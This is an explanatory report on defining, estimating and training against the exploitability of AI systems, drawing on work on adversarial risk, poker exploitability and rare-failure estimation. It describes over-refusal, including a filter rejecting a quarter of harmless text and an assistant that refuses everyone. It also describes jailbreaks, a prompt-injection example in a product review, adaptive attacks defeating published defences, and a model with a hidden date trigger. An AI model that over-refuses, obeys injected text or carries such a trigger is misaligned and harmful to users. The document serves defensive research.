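# Exploitability as a training target: defining, estimating and reducing what an adversary can make an AI system do

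## Average performance, worst-case performance and exploitability

Exploitability is the harm or loss that the best possible attacker can cause through an AI system, given limits on what the attacker may see, what it may change and what resources it may use. Ordinary performance is how well the system handles the requests people normally send. A system can serve its users well for months and still be highly exploitable. Developers usually look for such weaknesses by attacking a model after training it. A more ambitious approach is to estimate exploitability during training and make reducing it as important a training goal as usefulness.

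An attacker usually exploits a model combined with other components. A language model may have filters that screen its input and output, and tools such as a search engine or a payment service. The *controller* is the AI system whose answers or actions take effect, whether that is a model alone or a model together with its filters and tools. For an online shop's support assistant, the controller might consist of a language model, a filter over its replies, and permission to look up orders and issue refunds.

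### How a low average hides a rare failure

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to lower its loss, a score for how bad its answers are. They cannot score the model's answer to every possible request, so they lower the average loss over a sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the problem that lowering an average does little to prevent outcomes so rare that they hardly change it, however much harm they do.

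Suppose the shop's assistant makes a trivial mistake on 2 requests in 100, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. Suppose also that one particular request, which turns up once in a million, makes it refund an order nobody placed. If the false refund also counts as a loss of 1, it adds 0.000001 to an average loss of about 0.02, or one part in twenty thousand. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, it adds 0.001, which is still small. A training sample of 100,000 requests has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing that request, and giving the false refund more weight doesn't help if the sample lacks it.

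The failure's rarity also makes it hard to find by testing. A test on 10,000 ordinary requests will miss it 99 times in 100, and a test on a million will miss it more than a third of the time. Typical evaluation sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

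The assistant therefore looks safe, and in ordinary use it nearly is. At a million requests a day, it issues about one false refund daily. But if an attacker discovers the request that triggers the false refund and sends only that request, the assistant fails every time, even though the model has not changed. If the attacker sends it 1,000 times on top of a normal day's million requests, the rate of false refunds rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, while the average loss, which training was reducing, rises only from 0.020 to 0.021.

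In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind measured a gap between average and worst-case performance. They trained simulated humanoid bodies to stand and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. When starting poses were drawn at random, the median of five trained agents fell once in about 110,000 attempts. The researchers then used records from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often, to predict which poses were dangerous, and tried those first. The median search found a fall in 33 attempts. The search chose only among poses that the random draw could also have produced, so the same falls could occur in normal operation, though rarely. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures, and a simulated body is very different from a language model. But the size of the gap shows that an agent can pass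 thousands of random tests and still have failures that a targeted search finds quickly.

Great skill does not by itself close the gap between average and worst-case performance. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, describes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) how its researchers attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. Their attacking program used less than 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo and won 97 per cent of its games. Withstanding an opponent was the whole purpose of KataGo's design, so the result is harder to dismiss than an attack that fools an image classifier.

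Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs cause harm and disregard this randomness. If a request draws a harmful answer once in 100 tries on average, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Any figure for exploitability therefore needs an *attack budget*, which is the number of tries and the amount of computation, time or skill that the attacker may use.

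### Two mixes of requests, and the vocabulary of attack

The *ordinary query distribution* is the mix of requests that the controller receives in normal use. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, can approximate it directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew conversations uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The *adversarial query distribution* is an explicit, weighted collection or generator of requests chosen because they may make the controller fail. OpenAI also keeps such collections, called Challenging Prompts, which contain real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave.

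Williams and colleagues tested whether the two methods could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one release to the next, counting only kinds whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the categories that both methods covered, the replayed ordinary traffic was right 92 per cent of the time and the Challenging Prompts 54 per cent, which is close to chance. A hard set is thus a poor guide to what will happen on a normal day. But replay can miss very rare misbehaviour. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, and the shop's false refund is thirty times rarer than that. They still use adversarial tests for the rare and severe cases.

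A collection of attacks becomes a distribution once someone specifies how often each attack, or each kind of attack, occurs. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating a *red team*, the people or programs a developer uses to attack its own system, as a process that generates requests from such a distribution, with some probability that the next request causes a catastrophe. That probability exists even if the red team has not yet found a successful attack.

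How bad a result is depends on how much access the attacker had. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can see and change, and what counts as a failure. For the shop, it might allow the attacker to type anything into the chat but not to touch the order database, and count any unearned refund as a failure. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed threat model for GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI's researchers train to attack other models. The attacker may alter one tool result or a limited set of unprivileged files, usually sees the user's latest message, and may query the target a limited number of times. A controller that withstands this attacker may still fail against one who can alter several tool results at once.

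A *judge* must also decide whether each response is a failure. The judge may be a person reading transcripts or, as in the ChatGPT study, another language model with written grading instructions. Judges make mistakes, and these matter more when failures are rare. If a million replies include only one false refund, a judge that wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms.

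Two kinds of attack recur in this field. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. For example, a product review might contain a line telling a shop's AI assistant to send the customer's address to a stranger. The customer has done nothing wrong and may never see the line. Wallace and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to also cover a user's message that tries to override the developer's instructions.

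The standard remedy is *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that make the model fail and training it on them. The shop's engineers would collect false-refund requests, mark the right response to each, and continue training until the assistant refused them. Such training can go too far and cause *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses or fails to fulfil a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a customer might ask which cleaning products must never be mixed, and the assistant might decline to discuss poisonous gases. The same problem occurs with filters. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a filter meant to keep injuries out of short stories also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

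### Low stakes and high stakes

When the stakes are low, average performance is enough, and a controller doesn't need protection from its rarest failures. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if nobody much minds the outcome of any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. The developer can then train on whatever goes wrong, and the losses in the meantime are small.

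Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the largest possible loss from any one decision, and k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a result. The aim is to keep the total shortfall against a well-behaved system within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. A hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total shortfall. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Ordinary training methods provably meet such a bound for simple (convex) loss functions. Christiano offers reasons to expect similar behaviour from neural networks, but there is no proof.

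This argument still holds if the mix of requests changes, because retraining follows the mix as it shifts. An attacker is therefore tolerable in a low-stakes setting, as long as the developer notices the attack and repairs the model before the losses become large. A thousand false refunds of £20 cost the shop £20,000, which it can survive. But Christiano points out that a great many small decisions that people cannot understand could still add up to a serious decline.

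If the assistant can move money out of customers' bank accounts, or a similar model is available to people who want help with a biological weapon, even one successful attack may do unacceptable harm, and retraining the model afterwards would come too late to prevent it. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a kind of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assume that a careful judge can recognise a catastrophe during training but is too expensive to run on every output afterwards. People might closely check tens of thousands of outputs, for example, but not hundreds of millions.

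Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9 per cent is three nines. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that academic work on robustness tends to involve figures around 50 per cent, while his group wanted as many nines as it could get, at least on ordinary inputs. The shop's assistant has six nines against false refunds in ordinary use, but none against a person who knows the request that triggers them. Reliability can also drop without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Jacob Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

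### Exploitability as a training objective

The proposal is to train the controller to lower both its loss on ordinary requests and a penalty for how exploitable it is. The developer weights the penalty so that exploitability counts at least as much as ordinary performance. A model that became slightly more helpful but much easier to attack would then count as worse during training, not only in the report afterwards.

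*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an early form of the idea. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody will accept it even once. Before each real task, an adversary program acts as the environment and tries to lead the learning system into a catastrophe. If a judge finds one in the record, the record is added to the system's training data with a reward of −1, the adversary receives +1, and the practice starts over. The system starts the real task only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Searching every possible situation would also work in principle, but the search grows exponentially, so the method uses an adversary instead. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and did not expect it to work without other techniques.

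If the shop example is scored only on average performance, removing the false refund improves the score from 0.020001 to 0.02, which is next to nothing. With an equally weighted penalty for exploitability, measured as the system's failure rate against an attacker who knows the worst request, the same repair improves the score from about 1.02 to 0.02 and becomes the most valuable change training can make.

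The same sum can favor an assistant that refuses everyone. Such an assistant has an exploitability of 0 and an ordinary loss of 1, for a total of 1, which is lower than the total for the useful assistant with the vulnerability. This hardly matters if training can remove the vulnerability permanently. But if the best attacker finds another one each time, refusing everyone still gives the lower total. The sum therefore has to keep its term for ordinary performance, and the weight of that term needs thought. Ziegler raised the same worry about filters in his conversation with Filan, since without some measure of quality, a filter that labels everything unsafe would score best.

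Worst-case performance is also a coarse training signal, because fixing nine out of ten vulnerabilities can leave it unchanged. An explicit adversarial query distribution gives a finer signal. If the assistant fails on 200 of 1,000 collected attacks, its score is 0.2, and fixing any of those failures lowers the score. But the score only measures failures on that collection, so training might bring it down to 0.05 while one request outside the collection still works every time. Most of the doubt about the proposal comes from this gap between the attacks a laboratory has collected and the strongest attack that exists.

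Testing a model only after training takes fewer resources. Developers red-team the finished model, then patch what they can, add a filter, or hold back the release. But the failures they find had no influence on what the model learned before testing, and the next model may have new ones. Including attacks in training lets them influence every update, but a model's success on attacks it has practised is weak evidence of how it will handle others. Wallace and colleagues note that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. They propose training an attacker and defenders together, rewarding the defenders both for resisting attacks and for completing the user's task. OpenAI has used predecessors of GPT-Red in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2, so a version of this proposal is already in use, at least for prompt injection.

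Whether exploitability can have equal standing with usefulness depends first on whether it can be defined precisely enough to train on, since it refers to the best attacker and nobody has access to that attacker. It also depends on whether a laboratory can estimate it from a finite set of dangerous requests with an error small enough to trust, and on how much reducing it worsens the system for people who send ordinary requests. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2025) describes training on the average as accurate but brittle and training against the worst case as robust but conservative, and looks for a compromise in which robustness holds with high probability instead of always.

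## Theory: how exploitability can be defined

To train against exploitability, a laboratory needs a measure of it that it can define mathematically and at least roughly compute. Researchers have proposed several, some for image classifiers and some for games, and two of them can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### From the average to the worst case

Let m be the controller, x a request, y the right response, and ℓ(m(x), y) the loss when the controller answers x. Let D be the ordinary query distribution. In a separate DeepMind study from the one on falling humanoids, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from the *expected risk*, which ordinary training lowers:

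Expected risk = E[ℓ(m(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from D

The average, written E, hides rare failures and can be very hard to estimate. If losses have no upper limit, one disaster in a test sample can outweigh a million good answers, and a sample that happens to miss the disaster contains no sign of it.

The *worst-case risk* is the largest loss on any request that D can produce:

Worst-case risk = sup ℓ(m(x), y), over all (x, y) in the support of D

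The support is everything that D produces with nonzero probability. The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that no loss exceeds, which for a finite set is the largest loss. This definition leaves out frequency, so the shop assistant from the previous section has the same worst-case risk whether the request that triggers its false refund arrives daily or once a century. Nobody can compute this risk for a realistic system, because the search grows exponentially and the searcher would have to know the right response to every request, which is what the model is supposed to be learning.

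Uesato and colleagues therefore use a more modest stand-in, the local *adversarial risk*. For each sampled input, they consider only the worst input nearby:

L(m) = E[ sup ℓ(m(x′), y) over x′ in N(x) ], for (x, y) drawn from D

N(x), the neighbourhood of x, is the set of permitted inputs within a fixed distance ε of x. For a photograph, it might contain all versions in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Standard optimisation programs can search such a neighbourhood, and they need no new labels because a photograph of a cat altered so slightly still shows a cat. However, L(m) does not count failures far from all the sampled inputs, so it is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

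Requests in words have no such safe neighbourhood, because changing one digit of an order number can turn a valid refund claim into an invalid one. Suppose the assistant correctly grants a valid claim for order 1041, and correctly refuses the claim when the number is changed to 1047, which makes it invalid. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of adversarial risk, which give different results in this case. The error-region definition compares the response to the altered request with the right response to that same request, so it counts no failure. The prediction-change definition counts any response that differs from the response to the original request, so it counts the correct refusal as a failure. The corrupted-instance definition does too, because it compares the response to the altered request with the right response to the original. L(m) is of this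 last type, since it scores m(x′) against the original y.

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right to begin with and the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. We can reasonably assume that nearly identical photographs have the same right answer, but for a language model, somebody has to judge what the right response to each altered request is.

### What a weak attacker misses

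Even the local supremum is usually too hard to compute. A researcher runs one particular attack program, f, which takes each input and returns the most damaging neighbour it can find. The loss measured this way is the *surrogate risk*:

L̂(m, f) = E[ℓ(m(f(x)), y)], for (x, y) drawn from D

Papers on adversarial robustness report L̂(m, f), which can only understate the true adversarial risk, L(m). For any x, the attack program returns one member of N(x), and the loss on that member cannot exceed the supremum over all of them. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, so L̂(m, f) is never larger than L(m). Sampling error can make an ordinary test score too high as easily as too low, and a bigger sample shrinks that error. Testing a weak attack on more inputs measures that attack more precisely but does not correct the understatement.

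The guarantee covers only errors caused by using a weak attacker. In a finite test, the measured risk can still exceed the true risk if the sampled inputs are unrepresentative or the judge flags safe outputs as failures.

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two quantities *obscurity*:

Obscurity(m, f) = L(m) − L̂(m, f)

A model with high obscurity has many failures that f does not find, so a good score against f can mean either that the model has few failures or that f misses many of them. Obscurity cannot be computed directly because L(m) is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If f causes errors on 25 per cent of images and a stronger attack causes errors on all of them, the model's obscurity to f is at least 75 percentage points.

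Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences for image classifiers. They tested each one against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, then against other attacks with the same limit on pixel changes.

| Defence | Photographs | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which redraws an image to resemble the training images | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
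| High-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

The denoiser was originally tested on adversarial images built against the undefended classifier. It had also won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to the model. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell from 75 per cent to zero. They found an equally sharp drop for a detector of adversarial images. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 99.7 per cent of the images from an attacker who did not know about it and none from an attacker who did.

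Adversarial training gave a different result. The trained network classified 47 per cent of images correctly under an attack that follows the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel changes the loss, and 51 per cent under an attack that doesn't use gradients. The second attack succeeded where the first had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, but they found no sign that the network was obscured. Low obscurity does not imply low risk, since the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

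The table shows how large the error can be, but not how common obscurity is, because Uesato and colleagues picked four of the defences on the suspicion that they were obscured. Their suspicions were right each time, and they reached them before running the test by considering whether the original attack would have found failures if there had been any. That is often easier to judge than whether failures exist.

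### Exploitability in a two-player game

Game theorists measure a player's weakness against the best that any player could have done. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other side loses. Let u(m, a) be the controller's average payoff when it follows policy m and the attacker follows strategy a. The attacker's *best response* to m is the strategy that makes this payoff lowest. The *value* of the game, v, is the highest payoff that any policy can guarantee against its own best response:

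v = max over m of [ min over a of u(m, a) ]

The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which it falls short:

ex(m) = v − min over a of u(m, a)

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) uses this definition for poker, but rock-paper-scissors is easier to work through. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees an average payoff of 0, and no policy guarantees more, so v is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock with probability 1/2 and the other moves with probability 1/4 each also does worst against paper. This player loses with rock half the time and wins with scissors a quarter of the time, so the average payoff is −0.25 and the exploitability is 0.25.

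Subtracting from v separates avoidable losses from unavoidable ones, so a loss that every possible controller would suffer against a certain attacker doesn't count against any of them. Nobody knows v for a real AI system, so developers have to work with the harm itself. This doesn't change how controllers rank within one threat model, because v is the same for all of them. It does matter when comparing figures from two threat models, since the harder one may have a larger unavoidable loss.

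*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) defines exploitability slightly differently, as what the opponent would gain by switching from its current strategy to a best response. If the opponent already plays a best response, this figure is zero, even for a controller that loses every time. A laboratory that measured only how much a new attack improved on its existing red team could likewise underestimate how exploitable its system is.

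The zero-sum assumption also holds only approximately for AI systems. A false refund costs the shop about what the attacker gains, but a leaked home address may harm the customer far more than it benefits the thief. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that a game between an attacking and a defending model is zero-sum only if one model's reward is the negative of the other's. Otherwise, the attack that benefits the attacker most may not be the one that hurts the defender most, so a developer who cares about harm has to score attacks by harm rather than by the attacker's gain.

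Exploitability in a game also does not measure how hard the best response is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to one clever line of play. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable. The paper proposes training an attacker against each program and measuring how much training the attacker needs before it wins.

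Poker results suggest that the omission matters in practice. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, cite an experiment that ranked strategies in a six-card version of poker by their results against one another. The correlation between this ranking and exploitability was only 0.15 under one scoring method and 0.30 under another. In a 2010 competition between programs, the winner was more exploitable than three of the programs it beat. These results show that exploitability measures something other than ordinary playing strength. They give little evidence of how the programs would do against a determined attacker, because the opponents in those matches were not trying to find each other's worst weakness.

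### One set of attacks, two rankings

A laboratory with an explicit adversarial query distribution, Q, can use a much simpler measure:

Mean adversarial loss = E[ℓ(m(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from Q

This is the expected risk with Q in place of D. A random sample from Q estimates it without bias. But Q fixes how often each attack occurs, while a real attacker can choose one attack and use only that.

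Suppose a laboratory has collected three families of attack, such as role-play requests, requests in code and requests spread over several messages. Controller A fails on 1 per cent of requests from the first family, 1 per cent from the second and 40 per cent from the third. Controller B fails on 8 per cent from each. The laboratory weights the families 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, perhaps because the third is rare in its records. The mean failure rates are

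A: 0.60 × 1% + 0.39 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

B: 0.60 × 8% + 0.39 × 8% + 0.01 × 8% = 8%

By this measure A is almost six times safer. An attacker who knows the controllers will use the third family against A and succeed 40 per cent of the time, but can do no better than 8 per cent against B, so B is five times safer against that attacker. A has the better mean only because of how the families are weighted. If the third family had more than about 18 per cent of the weight, with the rest shared between the other two, B would have the better mean as well.

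However the attack families are weighted, their mean failure rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst family. The mean therefore understates what the best attacker can do with the same collection, and attacks missing from the collection widen the gap.

An attacker can exploit A's weakness without knowing which family of requests it lies in. If results are independent, trying one request from each family produces at least one failure from A with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60, or 41 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for B. A's lower mean is a fair guide to the harm only if attacks arrive in the laboratory's proportions, which is unlikely once attackers start telling each other what works.

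### Why the attacker needs a budget

With more tries, the difference between A and B disappears. If an attacker sends fifty fresh requests from the most effective family, A fails at least once almost certainly and B fails at least once with a probability of 98.5 per cent. In general, if each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

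For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as k grows. An attacker needs about 69 tries for an even chance against a model that fails once in a hundred tries, and about 693,000 against one that fails once in a million. With unlimited tries, an attacker will eventually break both, so a definition that doesn't limit the number of tries gives both the worst possible score. A laboratory could then make its model ten thousand times harder to break without improving its score.

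Jones and colleagues found that many requests to language models have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, including jailbreaks that the model refuses nearly every time. Because models sample their answers, a guarantee about the average answer also doesn't rule out individual unsafe ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem under which an ideally trained defender responds safely to every prompt, but *MAGIC* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns only the average over the defender's possible responses.

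The definition that fits the purpose best is the maximum over attackers within a budget. For a threat model T and an attack budget B,

ex(m; T, B) = max E[harm that attacker a causes through m], over all attackers a that T permits and that spend no more than B

A bigger budget cannot lower this figure, since an attacker need not use all of it. The definition covers attackers who make many different requests, repeat one request, or use early answers to choose later requests. It does not cover what an attacker with more resources could do. Any real attack within the budget gives a lower bound, for the same reason that surrogate risk does.

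A definition of exploitability needs to limit the attacker's computation as well as the number of tries. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier on 100 photographs, increasing the number of test changes their attack made before each step. The classifier gets 75 per cent right when nobody attacks it. Its accuracy fell to 29 per cent with 256 test changes per step, 21 per cent with 512, 2 per cent with 2,048 and zero with 8,192. A less efficient attack at the smallest setting left accuracy at 72 per cent, so a laboratory that ran only that attack could have concluded that the classifier was robust. An attack result therefore means little without the computation used, and results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one.

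Davis and colleagues take a similar approach to poker. They replace the single best response with a set of *response functions*, attackers that range from one that never adapts to one that finds the true best response. One attacker looks for weaknesses by sampling the opponent's play, and gets stronger with more samples. In a small poker game, they trained strategies that did better against this limited attacker than an equilibrium strategy did, even though the equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. A controller trained against a realistic attacker may therefore differ from one trained against an unlimited attacker, and each may do worse against the attacker the other was trained on.

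Jones and colleagues define three narrower quantities for an attacker who draws n requests from a fixed distribution and doesn't adapt. Let pᵢ be the probability that request i produces the harmful behaviour. The *worst-query risk* is the largest pᵢ among the n requests. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose pᵢ exceeds some threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the attacker sends each request once:

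Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The worst-query risk is 0.1 per cent, and no request exceeds a threshold of 1 per cent, but the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one request succeeds, is 63 per cent. Aggregate risk is a suitable measure when many people each try once. Now suppose that one request works half the time and the other 999 never work. The aggregate risk falls to 50 per cent, but the worst-query risk rises to 50 per cent, and an attacker who finds that request can use it repeatedly. This makes worst-query risk a suitable measure when attackers share what they find.

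### Catastrophes and the losses nobody can avoid

All these definitions assume that somebody can tell a failure from a success, and that the controller could have avoided the failure. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* builds both assumptions into a formal model. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an *oracle*, perhaps a quality analyst, decides which transcripts are catastrophic. The oracle can also examine transcripts of situations that never happened, so training can begin before the agent does any real work. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle.

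Christiano scores a learning method separately on its probability of catastrophe and on the total reward it earns if no catastrophe happens. With separate scores, no amount of ordinary usefulness can make up for a catastrophe, whereas enough of it could if the losses were summed.

A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Without the plausibility condition, an adversary could win with absurd inputs, such as by presenting the shop's assistant with a fabricated world in which every record is false and then blaming the assistant for being deceived. Christiano thinks that a human judge would not be enough for a powerful system, because a disastrous action may look harmless. He would use a team of people and AI systems that is more competent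 than the system in training.

He also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The agent then has to do as well as the best of these policies. This assumption makes the problem solvable, at least in theory, because a competent learning algorithm would need only a limited number of corrections before an exhaustive search stopped finding catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center later gave the example of an AI engineering assistant monitored by a program that detects catastrophic suggestions. It similarly assumed that developers can find a useful assistant that never sets off the detector.

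In the comments on the essay, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to Christiano's assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges only by outcomes, then for every catastrophic outcome there is some environment that produces it regardless of what the agent does, and no policy is safe in that environment. Shah argued that either the model must limit what the environment can do, or the oracle must judge the agent's actions by whether they would knowably lead to harm. In the second case, he argued, the method trains an agent to avoid only foreseeable catastrophes.

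Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the essay already covers this, because the oracle sees actions as well as observations and accepts only plausible ones. Shah answered that he wanted to know what an oracle would have to be like in practice, and that the essay should state this requirement openly. The commenter agreed, and had also pointed out that an agent told to prevent every catastrophe would put much of its effort into guarding against disasters and neglect its task.

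The same difficulty arises on a small scale in the shop. Two customers send identical messages saying their parcel never arrived, and one of them is lying. Without further information, no policy can refund the honest customer and refuse the liar. An oracle that judges outcomes would count the refund to the liar as a failure, and only an assistant that refused both customers could satisfy it. An oracle that judges decisions would accept a refund that followed the shop's rules. Shah's objection therefore bears on the threat model, which has to define failure so that some useful controller could avoid it.

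### The combined objective

With a budget in the definition, the training objective from the previous section becomes a sum for the developer to make as small as possible:

J(m) = E[ℓ(m(x), y)] + λ × ex(m; T, B), for (x, y) drawn from D

The weight λ sets how much exploitability counts. Suppose controller A fails on 2 per cent of ordinary requests and controller B on 4 per cent, and the attacker gets one try. With λ = 1, A scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 and B scores 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so B is better. A has the lower total only if λ is below 1/16. If the developer replaced the second term with the mean over the laboratory's collection of attacks, A would have the lower total for every λ, because both its ordinary loss and its mean are lower.

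Johanson and colleagues solved a problem of this form in poker. They began with programs that play a best response to one particular opponent. The program built to beat an opponent called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a bet per hand against it, but lost to all seven other opponents by between 305 and 701. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The researchers then changed the training game so that the opponent followed the known strategy with probability p and could do anything it liked the rest of the time. The resulting policy makes the following quantity as large as possible:

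p × (payoff against the known opponent) + (1 − p) × (payoff against the worst opponent)

If losses replace payoffs, dividing by p turns this into the combined objective with λ = (1 − p)/p, so an even split gives λ = 1. Johanson and colleagues proved that for every p above zero, the resulting policy does best against the known opponent among all policies whose exploitability stays below some limit. A developer can therefore treat λ as the weight of a penalty on exploitability or as a way to set a maximum for it. In Johanson and colleagues' poker experiments, large reductions in exploitability only slightly reduced winnings against the known opponent, but the game was simplified enough for a computer to calculate the best response. Experiments would have to measure how much helpfulness a language model loses at a given λ.

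A policy can be trained with gradients to reduce the penalty, even though the penalty contains a maximum. Lockhart and colleagues show that following the gradient of a policy's payoff against its current best response can improve its worst-case payoff. A trainer can therefore find the best attack on the current policy, adjust the policy against that attack, and repeat. Lockhart and colleagues prove that exploitability falls towards zero in small games where the program stores a separate probability for every action. In larger systems the best response can only be approximated, and *ApproxED* (2023) trains the approximate attackers at the same time as the policy they attack.

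With an approximate attacker f, however, training lowers the surrogate L̂(m, f), but the true risk is L̂(m, f) plus the obscurity. If the surrogate falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the true risk may have fallen just as far, or it may still be 50 per cent because training has only made the model's failures harder for f to find. The training record looks the same in both cases, so the laboratory has to test the model with a stronger attacker than the one it trained against to find out which has happened.

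## Theory: estimating rare failures by sampling dangerous queries

A laboratory has to estimate a failure rate before it can train against it. The obvious method is to sample requests from the ordinary query distribution, send them to the controller and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, and the laboratory then needs to know how high the true rate could still be.

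### How many clean tests a low failure rate takes

If the controller fails with probability p on each of n independent requests, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When this probability is below 5 per cent, the laboratory can reject that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value it cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives

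p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Uesato and colleagues, in their study of falling humanoids, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the car was worth releasing. Their own humanoid fell once in about 110,000 attempts, so they would need more than 300,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more attempts than its entire training used.

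Random tests are also a poor way to choose between systems. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training, 36 never fell during the random tests. The tests gave no way to rank those 36, although some were much more reliable than others. A training objective based on such tests would have the same problem, because it would be zero for most of the candidates.

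### Drawing dangerous requests and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* gets more information from each test. The laboratory draws requests from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for oversampling.

Let D(x) be the probability of request x in ordinary use, Q(x) its probability under the laboratory's sampler, and r(x) the probability that the controller fails on it. The ordinary failure rate is

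p = Σ D(x) r(x), summed over all requests x

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [D(x) / Q(x)] × r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over requests drawn from Q, in which a failure on x counts as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The laboratory can therefore estimate p by drawing n requests from Q, adding up D(x)/Q(x) for those on which the controller fails, and dividing by n. The estimate equals p on average, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every request that occurs in ordinary use and can make the controller fail.

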